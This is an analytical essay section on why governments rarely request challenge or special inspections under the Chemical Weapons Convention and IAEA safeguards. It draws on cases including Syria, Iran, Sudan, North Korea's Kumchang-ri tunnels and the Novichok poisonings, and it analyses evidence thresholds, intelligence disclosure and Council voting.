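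Nackaerts's predecessor, Olli Heinonen, attributed the reluctance partly to a misreading. In the Belfer Center's *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, he wrote that some people had taken the Board's words "in rare occasions only" to mean that the Agency need never use the power. He read them to mean that special inspections would be rare because most states cooperate. Libya and South Korea had both broken their reporting obligations, but they gave inspectors the access they wanted, so the IAEA did not need a special inspection. Syria had not cooperated, so that reason for restraint did not apply.

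The IAEA never requested a special inspection. In May 2011 it concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor, and in June its Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions. The Council took no action. The Board was willing to condemn Syria despite a divided vote, so it cannot have been avoiding confrontation altogether. It already had enough evidence for a finding, and if Syria had refused a special inspection, that would have added another breach but no information. But the delay had reduced what inspectors could learn. Syria had cleared the ruins soon after the raid, and the IAEA had warned in 2010 that Syria's refusals were putting the remaining evidence at risk.

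### Iran since June 2025

In Iran, the violence began without any request for a special inspection. By June 2025 the country had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, meaning that 60% of it was the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Little further work is needed to reach the 90% used in weapons, and the stock could then be enough for as many as ten bombs. The IAEA was also investigating traces of past nuclear work at undeclared sites. On June 12, its Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (Rauf 2025, *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*). Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on June 22.

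An operation of that size takes more than a day to prepare, so the vote is very unlikely to have prompted it. But other governments facing a formal finding may now see such a finding as the step before an attack.

The IAEA Director General's June 4 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), describes what followed. The Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but on November 20 Iran declared the agreement over. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The IAEA asked to visit, and Iran repeated that war and continuing threats made normal inspections impossible. On February 28, the United States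 and Israel attacked again.

In June, American leaders said that an interim agreement with Iran would bring the inspectors back, but Iran's foreign ministry denied agreeing to this, according to FDD's *To Police Any New Nuclear Deal, IAEA Access Is Needed — Urgently* (2026). FDD is a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. On September 9, the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action there unlikely because Russia and China opposed the resolution and have vetoes. In mid-November, the inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that in the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

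No public record shows the IAEA requesting a special inspection in Iran during this period, or a government proposing one. On June 10, 2026, the IAEA's Board (2026) adopted a resolution that called it "essential and urgent" for Iran to account for its nuclear material and grant access. The Board had used the same words about North Korea in 1993, but this time it did not mention a special inspection. The omission makes sense for the bombed facilities, because Iran had declared them. The IAEA therefore already had a right to inspect them, and a second right would not have made Iran let inspectors in.

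For undeclared sites, by contrast, a special inspection has been the IAEA's main legal route to access since February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the Agency wider access to places a state has not declared. Outside experts still preferred other steps. In the week before the Board's finding, *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) recommended reporting Iran to the Security Council and restoring UN sanctions, but did not propose a special inspection. A year later, FDD wanted Iran to apply the Additional Protocol again.

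Iran's record supports the claim that accused states retaliate. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, the month the Board first reported it to the Security Council, and resumed only under the 2015 nuclear deal. After a critical resolution in November 2024, it announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60%. It responded to another resolution in November 2025 by cancelling the Cairo agreement (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Albright and colleagues argued that referring Iran to the Council would strengthen the IAEA's investigation, because the Agency had stepped up its efforts and governments had given it more information after the Board's 2005 finding. They may be right, but inspectors lost access when Iran retaliated.

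All of these reactions followed votes or reports by the Board. Requesting a special inspection might have provoked the same retaliation, but the IAEA still took milder steps that did provoke it.

Iran has its own reasons to fear inspections. In November 2026 it told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked for assurances that nobody would misuse what inspectors learned, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). A government that expects more bombing will worry that an inspection report could help an enemy choose targets. A government with something to hide could make the same argument, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart. Rafael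 Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said in September 2025 that a full return of inspectors would reduce the chance of further military action, according to TASS's *IAEA inspections in Iran to protect republic from attacks on nuclear facilities*. If he is right, holding back from inspections can itself lead to escalation.

### Sanctions and force without a request

Several governments that did not request inspections imposed sanctions or used military force, which are more provocative, so fear of provoking the accused probably wasn't what held them back. Israel bombed Dair Alzour without first taking its suspicions to the IAEA. The United States placed sanctions on Sudan's army commander without asking for an inspection, and in 2018 it joined Britain and France in airstrikes on Syrian chemical sites.

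The nuclear cases are a weaker test than they look, because the body that would have requested the inspection was not the one that used force. If a state refuses its inspectors, the IAEA depends on a divided Security Council to respond, and it still has to work with that state afterwards. The Agency could therefore fear a confrontation that Israel was ready to start. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the same government can choose between an inspection request, sanctions and airstrikes, so its choice is better evidence of its motives. The United States, for example, preferred sanctions on Sudan to an inspection, which fear of angering Sudan cannot explain.

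Governments may be willing to escalate but still fear that requesting an inspection would let the accused state set the pace. A government that imposes sanctions decides when they start, how severe they are and when they end. If it requests an inspection instead, it has to wait for the accused state's answer with its own credibility at stake. If the state refuses, the government may have to threaten force when it would have preferred a limited penalty of its own choosing. This explanation fits the American record on Sudan, though no official has publicly given it as the reason.

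Even the narrower version does not explain Ukraine's restraint. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so an inspection request could hardly have made relations much worse. Russia could have asked to inspect Ukrainian sites in return, but Ukraine had already invited OPCW teams onto its territory. Ukraine could also have accepted a Russian refusal without looking weak, since it was already fighting Russia by every military means it had. Ukraine's government may instead have doubted that inspectors would find anything at a site Russia had days to prepare, and a search that found nothing would have given Russia a report to cite in its defense.

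## How much evidence does an accuser need, and what can an inspection prove?

A state needs little evidence to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under Article IX, it must have a "concern" about possible non-compliance and provide the "appropriate information" behind it. Parties must refrain from unfounded requests, but the article sets no standard of proof. According to the record of the 2002 Washington workshop in Tucker, the evidence can be far from conclusive, and the accuser need not reveal its sources. The Executive Council can decide afterwards that the request was abusive, but only by a two-thirds majority.

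Governments expect much more evidence than this from one another. A state that requested an inspection based on a rumour would be within its rights, but it would have to defend the request to allies, the Council and the press. That defence is harder because the law sets no standard of evidence that the accuser could show it had met. Each government decides for itself how much evidence is enough, and workshop participants expected political circumstances to decide this case by case.

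### Does the burden of proof grow?

Jonathan Tucker, who edited the workshop record, had argued a year earlier in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?* (2001) that the longer the right goes unused, the more politically charged a request becomes and the heavier the burden of proof on the state that makes it. If governments requested one or two inspections a year, which the workshop thought desirable, many would probably find nothing and nobody would be very surprised. A first request after decades without any is an extraordinary accusation, so other governments will want unusually strong evidence for it.

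Workshop participants saw signs of this after only five years. They agreed that disuse had created an unrealistic expectation that any challenge inspection should expose a clear violation. They also thought challenge inspections could no longer be called a normal part of the treaty's verification system, as its negotiators had intended.

Tucker's claim is plausible but hard to test. No state has ever made a request, so there are no early and late cases to compare. Governments may also have set the threshold this high in 1997, in which case the high threshold would have caused the disuse. The nuclear record offers some support for Tucker's claim, since the head of the IAEA's inspection department complained in 2010 that the threshold for special inspections had become very high. But the North Korean crisis had also happened by then, and it could have raised the threshold on its own.

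Some of the Washington experts wanted to break the pattern by lowering the threshold, though they expected many member states to object. The workshop also concluded that an unfounded request could harm the treaty as much as no requests at all. An accuser would therefore need a case serious enough to justify the request but not so inflammatory that the political consequences would deter it from making the request. The participants admitted that such a case would not be easy to find.

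### Iran's alleged stockpile

Around 2000, the United States appeared to have a serious case against Iran, a party to the convention. Its intelligence officials told Congress that Iran still held several thousand metric tons of chemical agent, some of it already in weapons. They also said Iran was seeking help from Russia, China and other countries so that it could produce more on its own. Iran denied the charge. The United States repeated it in public but never requested an inspection.

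Tucker called the reasons unclear and offered two guesses. The United States may have been unwilling to disclose the intelligence behind the charge, or it may have feared that Iran would ask to inspect an American site. His article also describes two embarrassing facts that Iran could have cited, which may have contributed. The United States had submitted the required declaration of its own chemical industry three years late, in May 2000, and the American law implementing the convention allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

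In January 2002 John Bolton, then the senior State Department official for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that challenge inspections might sometimes be the best way to resolve a suspicion, but no request followed. Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* (2007) lists China, Iran, Russia and Sudan among the countries that the United States had publicly accused without providing specific evidence or requesting an inspection.

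A more practical obstacle may have been that an inspection request has to name a site. A government can have good reason to believe that a country has a stockpile of several thousand tons without knowing which buildings hold it. One disincentive listed in Tucker's 2007 article is that inspectors are less likely to find proof if the accuser does not know exactly where the forbidden activity takes place.

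### The cost of showing evidence

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson have studied Tucker's first guess, the reluctance to disclose intelligence, across several kinds of international agreement. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) describes a "disclosure dilemma". Revealing what it knows about a violation benefits a government if others then punish or stop the violator, but harms it if the violator, or anyone else it is watching, works out how it got the information and changes its behaviour. The dilemma exists only where disclosure could bring both the benefit and the harm. Publishing a satellite photograph does little harm if everyone already knows about the satellite, or if the target cannot afford to move its work underground.

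Revealing evidence can make it much harder to gather more. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs, which alerted Serbian leaders, who then returned to mass graves and scattered the remains. After the United States published its evidence of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the director of the CIA circulated an internal damage assessment which found that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. A government can try to leave out the sensitive details, but then others must take its word, and they know that governments sometimes lie about their rivals.

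Carnegie and Carson (2019) propose an international body that can receive intelligence in confidence, check it, and publish only its conclusions. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted rules of this kind, and the United States then handed over material that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. Their paper, *The Disclosure Dilemma*, combines new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA with an analysis of every known case of nuclear proliferation. It finds that better protection of intelligence at the Agency led governments to share more of it, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The effect of secrecy alone is hard to isolate, because the IAEA strengthened its protection in the years after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme, when it was also making other changes. The remedy also gives power to governments with large intelligence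 services, because they can choose whose violations to report to the inspectors.

The procedure for a challenge inspection fits this remedy badly because the accuser's request goes to the whole Executive Council. The Council is supposed to be secure, but its members generally pass what they learn to their governments, and the Washington experts thought anything an accuser told it was likely to leak. The experts advised accusers to base their requests on press reports and other open sources as far as possible.

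The experts also described how an accuser can keep secret evidence from the Council. The request can be vague, and the accuser's observer can give the inspectors the details in confidence once they are on their way. The inspectors should then leave those details out of their report. In the workshop's invented case, the inspectors' written mandate mentions some photographs and a report by an American citizen but not the intercepted telephone call. This protects the source, but the governments judging the request see weaker evidence, so an accuser with an excellent secret source could look reckless to everyone except the inspection team.

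Secrecy better explains why no state requested a challenge inspection in Iran than why none requested one in Sudan. The United States could impose sanctions on Sudan's army without publishing its evidence, as the disclosure dilemma would predict. But any government could have cited the newspaper reports of September 2026 in an inspection request without exposing a source of its own.

### What inspectors can find

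A government that decides to show its evidence still has to consider what the inspectors are likely to find. They have 84 hours on the site, and laboratory work takes up much of that time. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat estimated that a team could collect and analyse at most two soil or wipe samples, two or three liquid samples, and one or two waste water samples. That is at most seven samples for the about 50 buildings in the imaginary Chamberlain complex. To be sure of having results before they leave, the inspectors should take their samples at least 48 hours before the end, so they have to choose the sampling points within the first 36 hours, while they are still learning the layout of the site.

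Inspectors analyse the samples with a machine that separates a mixture into its components and records a "spectrum", or molecular fingerprint, for each one. Because a full analysis could reveal a company's recipes, the inspected state can ask the team to use blinding software, which hides part of the result. The version Tucker described in 2007 compares the sample with about 2,000 stored spectra of chemicals on the treaty's lists and their stable breakdown products, and reports only the matches. The strictest of its five settings gives only a yes or a no, so the chemist cannot tell whether a match is exact or partial, or even whether the machine is working properly.

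A violator could exploit this by making a poison that is not on the lists, because the blinded machine would not show it. Ralf Trapp, a specialist in chemical disarmament, told Tucker that inspectors could insist on seeing the full results if the accusation concerned a new kind of agent. If the host refused, the inspectors would report that it had kept them from doing their job. Outside laboratories can run fuller tests, but the US Senate made it a condition of ratification that no sample leave American territory, and Indian law includes a similar right to keep samples in the country.

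The software would help little in a case like Sudan's, because chlorine is not on the treaty's lists. Inspectors would have to look for bombs or barrels adapted to spread it, and for records showing where each shipment went.

Managed access adds to the difficulty. In the workshop's scenario, the inspectors ask to sample what look like drums of chemical waste. Their hosts refuse and offer liquid from the site's waste-treatment plant instead. The samples come back negative, but the plant also treats waste from other factories in the area, so the inspectors learn little about the drums. The hosts have also sent the workforce home, supposedly to make the inspectors' work easier, leaving only the site manager to interview.

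Practice inspections exposed more ordinary problems. During one exercise at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once at a shift change, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. In Brazil, none of the inspectors spoke Portuguese, and those who spoke Spanish understood about three quarters of what they heard.

The British trials also produced advice for inspection teams. Inspectors should follow paper trails, check the host's statements against other evidence, look for anomalies and ask the host to explain them. They should not let the use of equipment dictate how they run the inspection. Inspectors can easily miss clues, and the host's behaviour can mislead them. When a host seemed too helpful, the inspectors became suspicious and felt that it was leading them. Inspectors also distrust a host that restricts them too much, so an innocent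 state can raise suspicion either way.

The British trials were meant mainly to work out how a host could admit inspectors without losing sensitive information, so they are better evidence about protecting secrets than about catching violators. Trials in Britain and elsewhere also used teams of only about ten people, a third the size of the team in the workshop's scenario. They do not measure how often a real inspection would expose a violation.

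The Washington experts doubted that inspectors would ever find filled chemical munitions. They thought a violator with such weapons on the site would almost certainly refuse entry, because refusing would harm it less than being caught. An accuser could realistically hope for, at most, a "whiff of cordite", meaning traces and inconsistencies that suggest a violation. If the experts were right, a refusal is strong evidence of guilt, and inspectors will mostly enter sites with no violation or sites the violator has already cleaned.

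### How much a clean result changes

Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that a site is violating the treaty. Suppose also that an inspection would expose a real violation 30 percent of the time and would never report one where none existed. These numbers are invented, but they can be used to work out how much a clean result should change the government's mind. In 100 such cases, 80 sites would be violating the treaty, and inspectors would expose 24 of them.

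| | Violation exposed | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty sites | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Innocent sites | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Of the 76 sites with a clean result, 56 are in violation, so after a clean inspection the government should still be about 74 percent sure of a violation, only six points less than before. Inspections would have to expose 75 percent of real violations for a clean result to lower that figure to 50 percent.

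The same table shows why the government might not request an inspection at all. The government believes the accused state is probably guilty, yet it should expect a clean report about three times in four. A clean report would be public, but the intelligence behind the government's remaining suspicion would stay secret.

Other governments have not seen that intelligence and may start out less suspicious. One that thought the charge as likely to be true as false would lean towards innocence after a clean result, putting the chance of guilt at about 41 percent. It might also trust the accuser less the next time. The inspection report is the only evidence that every party receives, and a government that would rather not impose sanctions on a trading partner can cite it as a reason to drop the matter. The accused state will encourage this, as Erehwon does in the workshop's story.

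An accuser doesn't have to accept that verdict. In November 2016 the OPCW's Executive Council ordered inspections twice a year at Barzah, a research centre near Damascus that the United States linked to Syria's chemical weapons. These were not challenge inspections. Syria had more than five weeks' warning of the first one, which did not cover every area. By March 2018 the Director-General had reported that the two most recent inspections found no listed chemicals in the samples and no activity that broke the convention. The following month the United States, Britain and France bombed the site.

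The three governments evidently did not believe Barzah was innocent. They may have been right, because a search for listed chemicals would not have settled whether Syria kept chlorine there for weapons. Greengarden makes this point, but also finds it unclear why the governments chose a site where inspectors had just found nothing wrong. The clean results made the attack harder to justify but did not prevent it.

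### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 the United States suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni), about 40 kilometres northwest of the Yongbyon complex. A hidden reactor would have violated the 1994 Agreed Framework. The United States negotiated directly with North Korea for a visit by American experts instead of going through the IAEA.

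The United States failed to get access on terms it would accept during two days of talks in Pyongyang in November 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times article *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. North Korea wanted $300 million for letting the Americans in. It dropped that demand in March 1999, when the two governments reached an agreement. According to the Arms Control Association, North Korea would invite an American delegation in May and allow further visits, and the United States would take a step to improve political and economic relations.

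Washington also provided a pilot potato-growing project and continued to send large amounts of food, which it described as purely humanitarian. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* estimates that after the inspection North Korea received 600,000 tons of food through the World Food Programme and other organisations, worth about $300 million, the same amount as the fee it had first demanded.

Fourteen Americans spent May 20 to 22 at the site, according to the State Department report reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). They found a large complex of empty tunnels, most of them still bare rock. The report concluded that the underground area, at its current size and layout, was unsuitable for a plutonium production reactor, especially one of the type at Yongbyon. A second team returned in May 2000 and found the site unchanged.

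North Korea's state news agency declared on June 7, 1999, that the first visit had shown American suspicions to be "totally unfounded" and had embarrassed the United States, according to the Acronym Institute. Critics in the United States replied that North Korea could still convert the tunnels to nuclear use later.

The clean result at Kumchang-ri was stronger evidence than one at a chemical plant would have been. North Korea had six months between the November talks and the visit, enough time to remove documents or equipment. But a finished reactor hall is much harder to hide than a few drums of chemicals, and bare rock is good evidence that nobody had built one. If an inspection had a 95 percent chance of exposing a reactor, a clean result would lower an initial suspicion of 80 percent to about 17 percent. The visit could not establish what the tunnels were for, and North Korea's explanations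 were of little help, since it had described the site both as a food store and as connected with national security.

The Americans who walked through the tunnels in 1999 correctly reported that there was no reactor there, but their visit could not show whether North Korea was enriching uranium elsewhere in the country. When American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002 over secret uranium enrichment, it admitted the work and then completed its withdrawal from the NPT, as a former State Department official recalls in the Hudson Institute's *Some Thoughts on How Not to Do WMD Intelligence*.

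### Inspections that clarify

Tucker and the Washington experts responded to this pessimism by arguing that governments expect the wrong thing from an inspection. Article IX gives the purpose of an inspection as "clarifying and resolving any questions concerning possible non-compliance", which does not require anyone to prove guilt. The experts advised an accuser to explain from the start that it wanted to clear up a concern, that it did not expect to catch a violator in the act, and that a failure to find proof would not establish compliance.

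An inspection can produce useful information short of proof. The calculation above allows for only two outcomes, but a real report could describe missing purchase records, ventilation that a fertiliser plant does not need, or drums that the host would not let anyone sample. These findings should raise suspicion even if every sample comes back negative. They could also lower suspicion if the host had a convincing explanation and documents to support it.

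In 2007 Tucker proposed starting with modest questions, such as whether a state should have declared a particular factory. Such a dispute can have an innocent explanation, and the accused government could correct its declaration without admitting to a weapons programme. A few such inspections might also make later ones seem less extraordinary. But the 2002 workshop had warned against using a challenge inspection for a trivial violation, and had recommended private consultations for minor concerns. A government with a small question can easily ask it in private, so it has little reason to request an inspection unless the answer is evasive.

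The approach also depends on how other governments interpret an ambiguous report. An accuser can announce beforehand that an inspection that finds no violation will not settle the matter, but the accused state may reply that no result would satisfy its accuser. The Executive Council must then decide what the findings mean, and many of its members will have reasons to favour one side.

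## How do alliances and votes protect a suspected state?

Syria's government used chemical weapons repeatedly after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and Russia defended it throughout. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites that they linked to the weapons. They had not requested a challenge inspection of any of them. Russia did not have the votes to stop an inspection, but it could protect Syria from the consequences of refusing one.

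### Syria's declaration and the joint investigation

On August 21, 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from 281 to 1,729 (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead*, 2017). The United States threatened air strikes. To prevent them, Russia urged Syria to join the convention and give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined on September 14 and declared 1,308 metric tons, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

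The UN Security Council backed the arrangement with Resolution 2118, which obliged Syria to give inspectors "immediate and unfettered" access to its sites. The Council also threatened sanctions or force if Syria broke the resolution's terms, but imposing either would have required another resolution, which Russia could veto. On the same day, the OPCW's Executive Council instructed the Secretariat to inspect any other site that a member state identified as part of the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General considered this unwarranted. A government that suspected an undeclared site could therefore name it for inspection without using Article IX.

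Inspectors could confirm the removal of only what Syria had declared, and reports of new attacks soon cast doubt on its declaration. In 2014 the OPCW set up two bodies that the convention does not mention. The Declaration Assessment Team questioned Syria about gaps and inconsistencies in its declaration. The Fact-Finding Mission examined reported attacks, many of them with chlorine, and established whether anyone had used a chemical weapon, but it had no mandate to identify who was responsible. In a foreword to Trapp and Tang (2021), *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW in 2014, defends both bodies as creative but consistent with the treaty's purpose. In April 2018, after four years of questions, the OPCW still could not verify that Syria's declaration was accurate.

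In August 2015, the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. It blamed Syrian forces for several chlorine attacks and, in October 2017, for a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia rejected the findings. It also vetoed three draft resolutions that would have extended the investigation, which ended in November 2017. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions on Syria that February.

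### Douma and the move to The Hague

On April 7, 2018, a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder onto an apartment building in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, and killed about 43 people. American, British and French air strikes followed a week later. The Fact-Finding Mission was already on its way, but explosives and a hostile crowd kept it out of Douma until almost a week after it reached Syria. In March 2019 it concluded that the attack had involved a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine, but it could not name the attacker.

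Western governments then moved the work of assigning blame to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 a special session of the convention's parties voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The new Investigation and Identification Team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the village of Lataminah in March 2017, according to an AFP report in Space War, *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020).

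In July 2020 the Executive Council condemned Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, as recorded in Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the places where it had made and stored the weapons used at Lataminah. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the parties voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its right to vote and to sit on the Council.

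The votes of 2020 and 2021 went further than some experts had expected. Jean Pascal Zanders, a researcher on chemical weapons, had told Greengarden that Syria would eventually return to compliance without any formal condemnation, because "states do not wish to rock the boat". Russia opposed the new team, the condemnation and the suspension, and lost each time. But it used its veto to block action in the Security Council, and the UN never imposed sanctions on Syria's government for using chemical weapons.

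### The votes in April 2018

If the United States had requested a challenge inspection in the week after Douma, stopping it would have taken the votes of 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members, so any 11 members could have protected the request by not voting against it. Greengarden names 12 members that had condemned Syria and supported the air strikes: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Turkey, the Netherlands, Denmark, Portugal, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. Without those 12, opponents of the inspection would have had at most 29 votes.

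The West has this advantage every year because the convention reserves ten Council seats for a group made up of Western European countries and others such as the United States and Canada. If that group stays united, a Western accuser needs only one more member from outside it.

A vote on another matter gives some idea of how many members might have supported Russia. On April 4, 2018, three days before the Douma attack, the Council considered a Russian proposal for a joint investigation with Britain of a poisoning in the English city of Salisbury. Six members supported it, 15 opposed it and 17 abstained. Members might have voted differently on Syria, but even if every abstainer had sided with Russia, Russia would have had 23 votes, eight short of the number needed to stop an inspection.

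Russia would have had a better chance of stopping an inspection if inspections required the Council's approval. Council decisions on matters of substance normally need two thirds of all members, which is 28 votes. The 2020 condemnation of Syria passed with 29, so it would have failed if two of its supporters had abstained, even though only three members voted against it. Many governments would rather not choose between Russia and the West, and when the Council has to vote to block an inspection, their abstentions help the accuser.

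### Must an accuser consult first?

Syria could also have argued that the request was premature. Its allies China, Iran and Russia read Article IX as requiring an accuser to first exhaust consultations with the suspected state and through the OPCW.

The European Union's reply rests on two facts. The article expressly protects the right to request an inspection, and the negotiators changed "shall" to "should, whenever possible". The change partly counts against the EU because it also added the word "first", and the negotiators evidently hoped that consultation would normally come before an inspection. But "should, whenever possible" only recommends consultation and does not require it. Zanders similarly wrote in a 2018 post on Arms Control Law that the convention encourages states to treat a challenge inspection as a last resort, but that each procedure can start independently and several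 can run at once.

Requiring states to exhaust every other procedure first would also defeat the purpose of short notice. The ten days for answering a direct question and the 60 days before a special session of all the parties would give a suspected state at least 70 days' warning of an inspection meant to come with 12 hours' notice.

The objection that consultation had been skipped would not have let Syria's allies stop an inspection in 2018. A member could have called the request abusive on those grounds, but 30 others would have had to agree. Syria could have made better use of the argument as an excuse for refusing entry, and Russia could have used it to defend that refusal. The argument was also factually weak, since the Declaration Assessment Team had by then been consulting Syria for four years.

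Russia had made a version of this argument in its own defense a month earlier. When Britain demanded an explanation of the Salisbury poisoning within about a day and a half, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, replied that the convention allowed ten days for an answer.

### Would a joint request have worked?

In 2019, Greengarden argued that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection together instead of bombing Syria, and that they could still do so. They had fired 76 missiles at the Barzah research centre near Damascus, so they knew which buildings they suspected. They could have based the request on the thousands of videos of chemical attacks that Syrians had posted, without revealing any secret source. A joint request would have spread the responsibility, leaving Syria no single accuser to retaliate against. If the inspectors found nothing, the allies could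 have asked again, because the convention sets no limit on the number of requests.

The argument is right about the Council, and could be stronger. If all 12 likely supporters had signed, none of them could have voted, and the remaining 29 members could not have stopped the inspection even with a unanimous vote.

Greengarden also expected the Council to block any retaliatory request by Syria as frivolous, but the allies would also have needed 31 votes to do so. Even the 29 members that condemned Syria in 2020, after the OPCW had formally blamed its air force, would have been too few. Syria and Russia could therefore have protected a Syrian demand to inspect an American or French site, even though they lacked the votes to protect Syrian sites. A joint request might still have made retaliation less likely, though Syria could have picked the accuser it most wanted to embarrass.

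Monitoring the exits, another supposed advantage, might not have kept Syria from moving its weapons. The notice period and the further 12 hours before recording had to start would have given Syria about a day to move trucks out unrecorded. Syria would then have kept the records itself until the inspectors reached the site.

Syria had also shown how it could delay an inspection without refusing it. In January 2017, two days before an OPCW team was due to set out for Barzah, Syria cited security concerns and asked for a postponement. The team had planned to visit on January 29 but arrived on February 25. A similar delay in a challenge inspection would have broken the treaty's deadlines, but the OPCW could not easily have dismissed the excuse in a country at war.

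If Syria had refused a challenge inspection outright, the accusers could have gone to the Security Council, where Russia would almost certainly have vetoed any penalty. They could also have asked the convention's parties to suspend Syria's voting rights, which the parties did in 2021 without a challenge inspection. A refusal in 2018 might have brought the suspension forward and persuaded some of the states that abstained to support it, since a refusal can be proved without laboratory evidence. But suspension would hardly have worried a government that had already accepted two rounds of American air strikes as a consequence of using chemical weapons.

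Syria's new authorities have destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs left from Assad's chemical programme, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026), so there was something to find. Inspectors might not have found it in 2018, however. A challenge inspection covers one site at a time, and American officials believed after the air strikes that Syria had scattered its chemicals far beyond the three targets, including in schools and apartment buildings.

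The Council would therefore probably not have blocked a joint request, but Syria would probably have refused the inspection or delayed it until the site was clean. The request would not have punished Syria for Douma, as the air strikes were meant to do. The better argument for it concerns the mechanism itself, because Syria was an unusually good case for a first challenge inspection. There was public evidence, there were a dozen willing governments, and few states other than Russia and its allies seriously disputed Syria's guilt.

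Besides Russia's protection of Syria, another plausible reason Western governments did not request a challenge inspection is that they already had other ways to investigate. They had inspectors in Syria under the 2013 decisions, regular visits to Barzah, a mission to establish the facts of each attack and, from June 2018, a team to assign blame. Together, these did much of what a challenge inspection would have done, and the team also assigned blame, which a challenge inspection is not designed to do. Because member states built these substitutes, Syria is weaker evidence of disuse than it first appears.

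### When the suspect is Russia

Russia does not need an ally to protect it in the Security Council, because it can veto penalties against itself. It has also faced some of the most serious accusations under the convention.

On March 4, 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. It accused Russia, expelled 23 Russian diplomats and invited the OPCW to take samples. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the British identification. Russia denied responsibility and denied that a Novichok programme had ever existed.

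Within two weeks of the attack, Zanders considered the possibility of a challenge inspection. He wrote on Arms Control Law that Britain would need "extraordinarily precise information" about where Russia had made or stored the poison. That could be hard to get if somebody had recently made a small amount. An assassin needs only a few grams, which a chemist could make in an ordinary-looking laboratory and carry in a pocket. Britain would have had much the same difficulty if Russia had been a small country without allies.

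In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. Doctors treated him in Berlin, and OPCW laboratories confirmed he had been exposed to a nerve agent similar to those in the Novichok family. In October 2021, 45 states jointly put questions to Russia under Article IX, and Russia sent its own questions to several of those states. No challenge inspection followed, either then or after five European governments accused Russia in 2026 of killing Navalny with another toxin.

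The episode is relevant to the proposal for a joint inspection request against Syria. The coalition was almost four times as large as the one Greengarden counted, and it was willing to confront a nuclear-armed state in writing, so a lack of partners cannot explain why it only asked questions. Unlike an inspection request, questions do not require the accusers to name a building, and they cannot lead to an inspection report that clears the accused state.

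In Ukraine the alleged violations are larger and continuing. In May 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian soldiers. It imposed sanctions, as it later did on Sudan. Chloropicrin is on the treaty's lists, so even an inspector using blinded equipment could detect it. But farmers use it to fumigate soil, so finding it in a Russian warehouse would not show that soldiers had used it as a weapon. Inspectors would need to find filled grenades or military records. They would also need to know which depot to search while the front was moving.

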